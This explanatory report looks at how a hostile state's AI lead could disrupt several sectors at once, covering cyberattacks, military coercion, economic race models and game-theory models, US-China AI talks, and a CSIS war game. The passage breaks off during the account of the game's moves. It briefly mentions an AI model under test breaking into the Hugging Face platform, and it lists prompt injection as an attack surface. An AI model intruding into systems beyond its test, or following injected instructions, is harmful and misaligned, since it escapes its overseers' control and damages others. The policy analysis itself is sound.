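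A hostile state with a decisive lead in AI could disrupt several sectors at once in four main ways. It could attack something the sectors share, or threaten a country with superior military force. Its companies could drive out foreign competitors across an economy. It could also supply AI that another country comes to rely on, and then withdraw it or tamper with it.

### Coincidence and common causes

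Sectors are very unlikely to fail together unless something connects them. Suppose, for illustration, that finance, energy, communications, logistics and industry each have an independent 10 percent chance of serious disruption in any year. All five would then be disrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years (a probability of 0.1⁵). This still overstates the risk of simultaneous disruption, because it includes years when banking fails in January and power fails in October. If each disruption lasted a week, all five would overlap about once in 150 billion years.

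Now suppose the five sectors also rely on one product, which has a 2 percent chance each year of failing in a way that stops them all. They would fail together on average once every 50 years, 2,000 times as often as by coincidence. Yet each sector's yearly risk of failure would rise only from 10 percent to about 12 percent, so a regulator who examined one sector at a time would hardly notice the problem.

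These numbers are invented, and real sectors would not all stop whenever a shared product failed. If each sector had an independent 50 percent chance of continuing by other means, all five would stop an average of only once in 1,600 years.

A hostile state could also disrupt several sectors at once by preparing a separate operation against each and starting them all on the same morning. If five such operations each had an independent 80 percent chance of working, all five would work about a third of the time. At 50 percent each, all five would work about 3 percent of the time. An attacker without a single target that all the sectors depend on therefore needs very reliable methods and enough skilled labor to prepare every operation, and an AI lead might provide both.

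The Federation of American Scientists divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. An AI lead mainly increases the threat. A product that five sectors share is a vulnerability whether or not any country leads in AI.

### Which assets matter to a whole country

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a way to sort the four routes. They ask which goods and technologies need attention from the highest levels of the state, and answer with a formula:

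Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-makers, so firms or individual branches of the armed forces tend to neglect it. Nationalization is the degree to which that cost or benefit falls on one country and not on its rivals. Because the three factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns, for example, are essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy them. Publications in basic science bring wide benefits, but rivals can read them too.

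Ding and Dafoe distinguish three "logics" by which an asset can become strategic. In the *cumulative* logic, experience, scale or an early start creates high barriers to entry. Chinese manufacturers still lag in aircraft engines despite government support, because research is expensive and the skills take a long time to learn. In the *infrastructure* logic, a technology brings benefits across an economy or a military. Railways did this in the United States by letting workers move, factories grow and food travel further. In the *dependency* logic, a country needs something that has few suppliers and few substitutes. Germany needed nitrates for explosives in the First World War, but Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply and a British blockade cut off the imports.

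The cumulative logic helps explain why a military or industrial lead might last, but not why it would affect many sectors. The argument about industrial competition also relies on the infrastructure logic, because it requires AI to make many industries more productive. Reliance on an adversary's AI is a clear case of dependency.

Cyberattacks fit this pattern less closely, because the attacker usually damages a product that someone else supplies. But buyers still overlook a similar risk. A bank that buys the same software as every other bank considers the risk to itself, and has little reason to consider what would happen to the country if all the banks failed on the same day.

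### Cyberattack through shared dependencies

A cyberattack on a shared product could reach every sector that uses it. The effects could appear within hours, though the attacker might need months or years to prepare. According to Foreign Affairs, two security firms used AI to detect vulnerabilities in PHP, software that underpins an estimated 70 percent of the world's websites. But the number of organisations that use a product is a poor guide to how much its failure would harm each of them. A power station does not need a website to generate electricity, and a bank whose public website went down might still be able to settle payments.

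Cyberattacks have seldom had the broad and lasting effects that people predicted. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, says this is because attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work within complicated secrecy rules, and assemble enough experts for sophisticated, large-scale attacks. He expects AI agents, which can pursue goals with some autonomy, to expand what cyberattacks can achieve, mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

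That shortage matters most to an attacker who wants to hit several sectors separately, since a bank and a power grid run different equipment. But each additional sector makes the combined effect harder to predict. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) draws on Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that failures in complex systems can interact in ways nobody foresees, especially when there is little slack. Such interactions make cascades more likely and harder to control. An attacker trying to delay a military deployment could disrupt its own trade, although one that only wanted chaos might not care.

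The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, say defenders are usually at a disadvantage because they must protect every asset all the time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. One success is enough for a single break-in, but to disrupt five sectors, an attacker must succeed at least five times or find a target that all five share. Defenders can give such shared targets extra protection.

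AI could make the defenders' disadvantage worse. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) points out that the most powerful AI takes a lot of computing power to run. An attacker can use it against one part of a network, while a defender may not have enough computing power to use it across the whole network.

Burdette and colleagues at RAND are more optimistic about the long run. They reason that if AI writes better code, attackers will have fewer flaws to find, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*. But AI security tools would become targets themselves, and an attacker who took over one might gain access to a whole network. Defensive AI has already had some success. After an AI model under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, the company detected the intrusion almost instantly with the help of AI agents, according to the Irregular Warfare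 Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*.

Attackers could benefit from AI before defenders do, because new code replaces old code slowly, especially in critical infrastructure. A hostile state with an AI lead would have its best opportunity to attack before defenders caught up.

A hostile state might not need much of a lead, however. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares how AI agents and people perform in offensive cyber operations. If novices can now use AI for such work, many states can too. A lead would still give a state a stock of software flaws that others don't know about, but only until the defenders' own models could find them. Sperisen and colleagues also call for more realistic tests against active defenders, because the simpler tests are now too easy for AI agents. An agent's success in a simple test is weak evidence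 that it could disrupt a well-defended bank, let alone five sectors.

Even if a country doesn't lead in AI, its government and companies can make such an attack less damaging by using different suppliers, repairing flaws early and keeping manual controls. Fear of retaliation may also deter the attacker.

### Military coercion

Military superiority could affect every sector, because a government that gave in to threats might have to make concessions on trade, energy, finance or anything else. If it refused, the stronger state could blockade its ports or bomb its power stations. A threat can work within days, but the forces that make it credible take years to build. It is doubtful whether an AI lead would produce such forces.

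A January 2026 RAND report by Burdette and colleagues, summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, divides warfare into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. A state with an AI lead would have a strong claim to decisive superiority if it could win most of these competitions and keep winning them.

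ScienceBlog gives an example of how quantity could beat quality, in which 300 superb autonomous fighters, each able to destroy nine enemy aircraft for every loss, face 950 cheaper drones. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of attrition, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

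The drone force might also be cheaper. According to an estimate in ScienceBlog, a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so three robotic fighters would cost less than two-thirds as much as one J-20. Lanchester's law is a simplification, though, because it assumes that all the aircraft on both sides can keep firing at the enemy.

The result also depends on how large the gap in quality can become. Burdette and colleagues take their nine-to-one ratio from a comparison of Germany's Me 262 jet with the American P-51 Mustang in 1945, and suggest that no one could have a much larger advantage over a sophisticated rival. People who expect superintelligence have no reason to accept a limit based on aircraft from 1945. If the ratio were 100 to one, the weaker side would need ten times as many drones, which would cost more than twice as much as the better force.

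Greater intelligence also has limits in finding targets. Combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method always solves it quickly. ScienceBlog reports that a clever defender could exploit this with decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. But "NP-hard" describes the worst cases, and an army that usually found most of its targets could still do terrible damage.

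Burdette and colleagues also do not expect the best AI to replace the chain of command. Senior officers would still set objectives and let local units decide how to meet them, because headquarters and the front line each know things the other does not. Any advantage in command would therefore depend as much on organisation as on the quality of the model.

The report advises the American military not to plan on having an "unassailable" first-mover advantage, and the same advice could apply to China's military. But the authors describe their assessment as preliminary, and their long-run optimism about cyber defence concerns battle networks. It may not apply to a small water company with old equipment and little money. A state that fails to gain military superiority could still disrupt civilian services.

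*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) estimates that an AI system could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for breaking a code for a few hundred dollars. A team of human experts might spend a million dollars to produce one promising but unlikely idea. Even if nearly all of the AI's algorithms failed, one success might be enough to break the code.

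This works best when an answer is easy to check, and the paper suggests that this may be true of methods for finding undersea vehicles. But armed forces often need a decade to make even modest changes to nuclear warheads, so a newly discovered weakness could go unfixed for years. In November 2025 Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they warned that a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret.

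A stronger military may also fail to coerce a weaker opponent. *خسارة حرب المستقبل* (Scharre, 2026), an essay in Arabic translation, describes the 39-day war with Iran in 2026. The United States controlled the air and made more than 13,000 strikes, but Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Scharre concludes that the United States did not achieve its aims, although it was far stronger by every measure. When he wrote, Iran still controlled the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes.

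This war shows that a government under heavy attack may refuse to give in, and that a much weaker country can threaten energy and shipping together if it controls something both depend on. But it is only one war, and it did not test a decisive AI lead.

### Industrial competition across an economy

If AI made one country's firms much more productive, they could take customers from foreign rivals in software, manufacturing, finance and logistics. Water companies and local hospitals would face less direct competition because they serve people nearby. Firms would probably need years to reorganise their work, build factories and win customers.

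The losses would be both broad and lasting only if AI raised the leading country's productivity across many sectors and was hard for others to copy. Foreign firms could catch up by adopting AI later if it were easy to copy, and the damage would stay within one industry if AI created high barriers only there. Economic models add a feedback effect in which a richer leader buys more computing power.

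A country can also have a useful technology but fail to spread it. Ding and Dafoe describe how Germany developed better radar than Britain in the 1930s, but its navy did not share its work with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected British bombers, but no fighters went up to meet them. Britain built its radar into a working air defence system and gained more from it than Germany did. A government whose ministries and companies did not share their AI with each other could waste its lead in the same way.

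Some of the benefits also reach other countries. Ding and Dafoe cite research finding that distance weakened knowledge spillovers 20 percent less than it had before, partly because firms were doing more of their research abroad. Cheaper goods benefit foreign customers even when local manufacturers lose. Governments that fear displacement can subsidise industries, restrict imports or help their own firms to adopt AI.

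The decline would be gradual, so it counts as disruption only in a loose sense. The greater danger may come later, if a country's own chip and cloud companies no longer exist and its remaining firms have to buy chips and cloud services from the leading country.

### Reliance on an adversary's AI

A supplier could disrupt every sector that depended on its AI without breaking into their systems. The speed of the disruption would depend on what customers had bought. The supplier can cut off a cloud service in minutes. If it stops delivering chips, existing chips keep working, so the shortage grows as they wear out or demand rises. An open-weight model that a company runs on its own computers remains available even if its developer disappears.

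Ding and Dafoe similarly distinguish assets that a state has to keep buying from technologies that it can acquire once. Chinese open-weight models may therefore give Beijing less power to cut off foreign users than a popular Chinese cloud service would, though the models could still contain hidden faults.

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) define the term as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI. They compare it to air power, where a country that buys fighters it cannot build must rely on a foreign partner, and one that borrows an airfield can lose access to it. They propose measuring the domestic share of a nation's computing power and of the frontier models it uses. A country that controlled 40 percent of its computing power and one in five of its models would score 0.4 and 0.2. These scores would measure how much a country depends on foreign AI but not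 how much harm losing it would do, since losing a foreign chatbot is less serious than losing the system that schedules a country's trains.

Buying foreign AI can let a country grow beyond the limits of its own electricity, water, chips and skilled workers, but an adversary could then withhold access to that AI. The country would need time to expand its own resources, and some would take longer than others, so it might have plenty of chips but lack the power to run them. Clancy and Naugle's model is qualitative and assumes that states will compete by manipulating access to AI, so it shows how such a contest could work but isn't evidence that one will occur.

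Manipulation may be more dangerous than withdrawal because users might not notice it. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British government, warns that attacks on AI in military or critical infrastructure systems could undermine strategic stability. It found that researchers had concentrated on the benefits of AI that works and paid little attention to the effects of disrupting or denying these systems. The attacker does not have to be the supplier. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones, and when a data centre serves many sectors, they all depend on it, whoever owns it.

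The supplier would not need the best AI, since customers may choose a cheaper product that is good enough. But it could probably use its power fully only once, because customers who lost a service or discovered tampering would look for another supplier. Even a threat might drive them away. Customers can prepare by testing what they buy, keeping a second supplier and having an open-weight model ready.

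### Recovery as a source of advantage

In a paper RAND published in July 2026, Jackson treats resilience as a way for countries to compete. Building on work by Jeffrey Ding, he separates the sprint to develop advanced AI from the marathon of using it. The winner of the marathon is the country that accumulates the most benefit after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

An invented example shows how a follower could overtake a leader. The leader gains 10 units a year from AI and loses four to accidents. The follower starts two years later, gains the same 10 units and loses only two. The leader nets six units a year and the follower eight, so the follower draws level eight years after the leader began and then pulls ahead. Jackson thinks that even modest advantages in resilience could have this effect.

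Jackson's argument depends on the competition being a long one. If the leading country's gains kept growing, or if it used its two-year lead to stop the rival, the rival's lower losses might not matter. Jackson limits the argument to futures between extreme abundance and human extinction.

Adopting AI quickly can weaken the leading country. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. If a hostile state put similar agents into its banks, factories and power grid before it could manage them, these sectors would come to depend on the same systems, and the state would have more to lose from retaliation.

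Jackson is mostly concerned with AI incidents in general, not with deliberate attacks by a hostile state. Many of the same preparations would help against an attack, because a hospital needs backup power whether an accident or an enemy caused the outage. But an enemy can study the backups and attack them too. Resilience is also less useful against industrial competition, which may cause no sudden failure to recover from.

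In the earlier example, suppose backups raised each sector's chance of carrying on after the shared product's failure from 50 percent to 80 percent. That failure would then stop all five sectors only once in about 156,000 years. But this assumes that the backups are independent, and often they are not. Emergency generators need fuel deliveries, and fuel companies need telephones and payments. A bank that tests its generators on an ordinary day does not learn whether they would keep running if the telephones were also down.

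## Economic simulations and models of an AI race

Industrial competition could do lasting damage only if an AI lead were hard to copy. In a report that RAND published on 23 February 2026, Tobias Sytsma models when a head start in AGI fades and when it becomes a *decisive economic advantage*, in which economic feedback widens the lead until the follower can no longer contest it.

### Two economies and the gaps between them

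In the model RAND describes, a leader and a follower each produce one good, using capital, human workers and AI. Output per person is

y = k^α × [X(1 + ηa)]^(1 − α)

Here k is capital per person, X is the quality of the country's technology, a is the number of units of AI labour per human worker, and η is one unit's output relative to a human worker's. α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. AI labour is added to human labour, so with one unit of AI labour per worker and η equal to 4, the country has the equivalent of five times its human workforce.

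The rest of the model follows the gaps between the two countries, measured in natural logarithms. A gap of 0.1 is a lead of about 10 percent, and a gap of 4.6 is a hundredfold lead. The income gap is

Δy = αΔk + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where Δk is the gap in capital, Δx the gap in technology and Δz the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI each economy actually uses. If investment responds quickly to productivity and capital costs the same in both countries, Δk equals Δx + Δz, and so does the income gap.

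Three more equations give the yearly change in technology, deployment and hardware:

- Δx′ = φ + λxΔx + βΔz
- Δz′ = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ(Δz − Δh)⁺
- Δh′ = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts for a set time and then fades. Each λ describes how a gap's size affects its own growth. A negative λ means the follower catches up through copying and investment. At −0.14, for example, a gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means better AI speeds up AI research, so a larger gap grows faster.

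The other terms connect the gaps. Countries learn from using AI (β), better AI encourages wider use (ρ), and a richer country builds more chips and data centres (μ). The τ term holds deployment back, but only when the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware. In that case Δh also replaces Δz in the technology equation, because firms can learn only from AI they have the hardware to run.

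### When a lead feeds itself

Once the head start has faded, the gaps either close or widen. With ample hardware, they close if both of these conditions hold:

- λx + λz < 0
- λx × λz > β × ρ

The first condition fails if AI research is self-reinforcing enough. The second fails if catching up is too slow to offset the loop in which use improves AI and better AI encourages use. If either condition fails, even a tiny head start grows.

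Sytsma illustrates this with two invented sets of values. In his "scaling wall", the technology and deployment gaps both decay at −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of the decay rates, 0.0625, is far more than the product of β and ρ, 0.005, so the lead fades, halving about every four years in the long run. In his "development flywheel", the gaps both decay at −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The product of the decay rates, 0.04, is then far less than the product of β and ρ, 0.81, so the lead grows even though research is not self-reinforcing.

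The income gap also grows implausibly fast. The logarithm of the income ratio rises at 70 percent a year, so a leader that was 10 percent richer would be about 27 times richer after five years and nearly 800 times richer after six. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap would in some cases become very large but finite instead of growing without limit.

Long before that, the flywheel's leader would run short of hardware. The conditions for a lead to fade then become:

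- τ > λz, which is true in every simulation because λz is always negative
- λx + λh + μ < 0
- λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ

The flywheel's hardware gap decays at −0.2 and its μ is 0.1. The left side of the last condition is therefore 0.02 and the right side is 0.09, so the lead still grows, but at 15 percent a year instead of 70. A leader that began 10 percent richer than its rival would need about 25 years to become a hundred times richer, compared with five and a half years if hardware were unlimited.

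The same arithmetic for four of Sytsma's examples shows how much hardware can matter:

| Example | Ample hardware: λx × λz against βρ | Scarce hardware: λx(λh + μ) against βμ | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 > 0.005 | 0.06 > 0.0005 | Fades |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 < 0.08 | 0.015 > 0.01 | Grows until hardware runs short, then fades very slowly |
| Development flywheel | 0.04 < 0.81 | 0.02 < 0.09 | Grows |
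| Intelligence explosion | −0.01 < 0.01 | 0.005 < 0.015 | Grows |

In the "stable gap", a hardware shortage makes the lead shrink instead of grow, though the lead would take about 32 years to halve. A shortage does not always help the follower, because a leader that grows richer can afford to relieve it sooner. Slow investment helps the follower even less, because it delays the growth of the income gap but does not stop a lead that fails the last condition from growing.

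### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the true parameter values, so RAND ran the model with randomly chosen ones. Some ranges are based on evidence, such as the range for λz, which comes partly from how fast people adopted smartphones. Others are guesses, and because β and ρ have no precedent, Sytsma let them take any value from 0 to 1. He drew each parameter independently, with every value in its range equally likely.

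He combined head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months with fast and slow investment, and ran each of the eight combinations 500 times over 20 simulated years. The months measure how long the leader has an outside advantage, such as better research institutions, unlike the months in Bessent's estimate of the American lead. The size of the advantage also varies at random. At most, a 24-month head start would put the leader about seven times ahead in a single dimension, such as technology.

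| Head start | Investment | Lead fades (%) | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold (%) | Lead reaches 100-fold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
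| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

The lead grew in 79 percent of the 4,000 runs and reached a hundredfold in 51 percent. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often leads faded, because the conditions above contain no term for the head start. If the model is right, whether a lead in AI helps the leader pull further ahead matters more than whether the American lead is three months or nine.

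RAND counts every growing lead as a decisive economic advantage, even those below a hundredfold. In that group, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years, which few governments would consider decisive.

The leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a hundredfold income gap in 20 years, starting from equal incomes. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

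### Why 51 percent is not a probability

The share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap depends on how often Sytsma's random draws included self-reinforcing AI research. He drew λx between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs included it by assumption. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing research, 80 relied on reinvestment in hardware, and only two relied on the pure flywheel.

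About 2,500 runs must therefore have had self-reinforcing research, and roughly 78 percent of them reached a hundredfold gap. Of the 1,500 or so without it, about 5 percent did, and the lead faded in more than half. If self-reinforcing research had a 20 percent chance of occurring and the rest of the model were right, the chance of a hundredfold gap would be about 20 percent. If it had a 50 percent chance, the figure would be about 42 percent. Sytsma does not present his shares as forecasts, but quoting the 51 percent alone would treat an assumption about how likely self-reinforcing research is as a finding.

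The upper limit of 0.50 is an estimate based on guesses. Sytsma starts from work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggesting that automated research might speed up progress in AI software three to six times. He uses a fourfold speed-up and assumes that half of software progress improves technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the upper limit would be about 0.2, and research would be self-reinforcing in only about 40 percent of the draws.

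The model therefore raises the same question about automated research that divides Aschenbrenner and his critics. In these simulations, a lead can also become extreme without a research explosion, but it rarely does.

### What a follower could do

RAND also reran the races that had reached a hundredfold gap, with the follower acting once the leader was five times richer. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the percentage of races in which each policy prevented the hundredfold gap within 20 years.

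| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing research | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

When denial did not prevent a hundredfold gap, it sometimes delayed it. The strong version of denial delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years when research was self-reinforcing and by 6.9 years when it was not.

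Containment lowers β, ρ and λz, but ρ and λz do not appear in the condition that decides whether a lead fades when hardware is scarce. This may be why containment did so badly. In the flywheel example, medium containment would slow the lead's growth only from 15 to 14 percent a year. Medium denial, which also reduces the leader's spending on hardware, would slow it to between 5 and 6 percent.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this better when research is self-reinforcing. In that case, strong denial worked about 25 percent of the time if the follower acted early, compared with 11.5 percent if it acted at a fivefold gap. Without self-reinforcing research, strong denial worked about equally often across the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it worked three times as often as weak denial. These results come from only about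 80 races.

Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. The United States now restricts chip exports to China, but the United States is usually judged to be ahead, and Sytsma did not simulate a leader holding back a follower. If China took the lead using chips it made itself, American export controls would have much less effect on it.

### From income to disruption

The model measures how much richer one country becomes than another. Each economy produces a single good, so the model has no banks, power stations or telephone networks that could fail, and it cannot show whether an AI lead would disrupt several sectors at once. The follower could even grow richer while the gap widens. RAND states that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can coerce anyone. The results are therefore mostly relevant to whether an AI lead could become large and lasting,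 which is the second of the five steps in the argument.

Even on that question, the model's assumptions are strong. It assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, so a shortage of people, which might otherwise limit the leader, does not. In an appendix, Sytsma also considers AI that replaces people less than perfectly. If AI already supplies nine times as much labour as people do, a 10 percent lead in the use of AI adds about 9 percent to a country's effective labour under perfect substitution. It adds 7.5 percent when the elasticity of substitution is 2, meaning that AI and people replace each other less easily. Sytsma finds no general rule about whether imperfect substitution makes leads more or less decisive, because the effect depends on how much AI each country already uses.

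The model also assumes that nobody misuses AI, that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend, and that people never lose control of them. If such failures were more common in the country that moved fastest, as Jackson fears, they would reduce its lead. The model leaves out trade between the two countries too. A follower that could import the leader's cheap AI products would be less poor than the model implies, but it might also have less reason to develop its own AI.

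### When racing is the rational choice

Neither country in Sytsma's model makes any decisions about racing until the follower intervenes. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also written for RAND, models the decision to race. Two countries simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving up some precautions, and exactly one gets AGI first.

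The first country to develop AGI receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, which is positive because that country can still adopt the technology later. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger of accidents, misuse or war. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a chance x, less than one half, of coming first. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first.

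If the rival holds back, a country gains by accelerating when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the increase in the country's chance of coming first multiplied by the value of coming first. If the rival accelerates, the country incurs c anyway, so it always does better by accelerating too. When the inequality holds, the race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates although both would prefer mutual restraint. When c is larger than the left side, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

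Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. One country's expected payoffs are:

| Its choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Accelerate | Baseline | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Baseline | Accelerate | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 6.0 | 5.0 |

When c is 1, accelerating against a cautious rival yields a payoff of 7.2, compared with 7 for restraint, so restraint breaks down. When c is 2, accelerating yields only 6.2, so restraint can hold.

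People who fear a hostile state's AI lead would dispute the assumption that B is positive, because they expect the country that comes second to suffer. If B were −4 in this example, the left side would rise to 2.8, and a danger of 2 would no longer be enough to prevent a race. Believing that AI leads are decisive therefore makes racing more attractive, whether or not the belief is true. Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy is partly meant to make coming second less disastrous, which in this game would mean raising B.

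Abraham and colleagues also assume that two racing countries create no more danger than one. If the second country to race added more to the danger than it gained by racing (1.2 in the first example), it would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated. They list relaxing this assumption as a possible extension, along with unequal payoffs, private information and more than two players.

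They then let the game repeat until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it does not arrive, and the countries collect smaller benefits from ordinary AI. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

C is what a country earns in a round when both hold back, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. In the example with c at 1, the second bracket is 0.2, so C must exceed F by about 0.02 if p is 0.9 and by 0.2 if p is 0.5. The nearer AGI seems, the more a country must earn from mutual restraint before it arrives. Restraint seems unlikely to earn more than accelerating alone, since a country with better AI can usually sell more of it.

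Restraint is more likely if countries can respond to each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If AGI is far enough away, this works as long as countries do better in each round when both hold back than when both race, which is a more plausible condition. It also depends on verification, as in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*

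### The US–China dialogue as a test of restraint

American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, in exchanges that China Daily described as candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Berkowitz reported that the White House expected a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

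The channel is meant for warnings about dangerous incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. McGuire, who warned about Chinese cyber capabilities, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

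By mid-November there were still no public details about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Before leaving for Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, Bessent described wider aims, including shared practices for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

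Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent said the next day they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In the more general Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi tells Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

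Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would contain or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The accounts of the summit by KJZZ, Mint and VOA do not mention a formal session of the dialogue.

In Abraham and colleagues' terms, neither government has announced that it will stop accelerating. The incident channel covers what happens after something goes wrong, and the military understanding covers how armed forces use AI, not how fast companies develop it. The talks are therefore not evidence that restraint fails, because neither side has publicly committed to it. They could still help make restraint possible. If the governments told each other about serious accidents, they might come to share a higher estimate of c, and the staff who handled the alerts could gain some of the experience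 needed for verification.

There is little sign yet that Washington considers the danger greater than the prize. VOA quotes Trump in Shenzhen calling the technology "almost completely good" and opposing anything that would "control or stifle" it. According to Mint, his administration had also tightened scrutiny of chip exports to several countries that week and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. These measures resemble Sytsma's full-stack denial, with the leader applying them to the follower.

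Such restrictions may also encourage the investment they are meant to prevent. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was developing its own. Trump said of American chips in general, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," KJZZ reported.

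## Government crisis exercises and war games

In the game-theory models of an AI race, each government knows what it stands to gain or lose. Officials in a real crisis would know far less, and researchers use *tabletop exercises* to study how they might behave. In these structured discussions, participants play decision-makers responding to an invented crisis. Organisers often call the exercise a war game if an opponent reacts to the participants' decisions.

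### Congress against an AI agent

On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise simulating a Chinese cyber campaign against the United States. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group of lawmakers from two US House committees, one on homeland security and one on competition with China, played the American government. An AI agent, also named Red Kraken, played the Chinese government. Its training material included Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

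*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a game set in the summer of 2027. In the scenario, China was holding its largest exercise yet around Taiwan, in effect quarantining the island, and American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that US forces would need. Beijing wanted to move against Taiwan, delay the American deployment and create political pressure inside the United States. The lawmakers playing could not tell whether China was bluffing, blockading Taiwan or about to invade. They had to choose which networks to defend first and judge whether moving troops would deter China or make the crisis worse.

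Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread across ten "attack surfaces", or places where an attacker could do damage. Five were traditional: ports, ship tracking, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five were stolen credentials, misinformation, sensor manipulation, software that optimises logistics, and prompt injection (tricking an AI system into following malicious instructions). A side won a surface by placing three more tokens on it than its opponent did.

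The game had three moves:

1. The lawmakers spread their defences across the traditional and the AI-related surfaces. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. Rail and aviation kept running.
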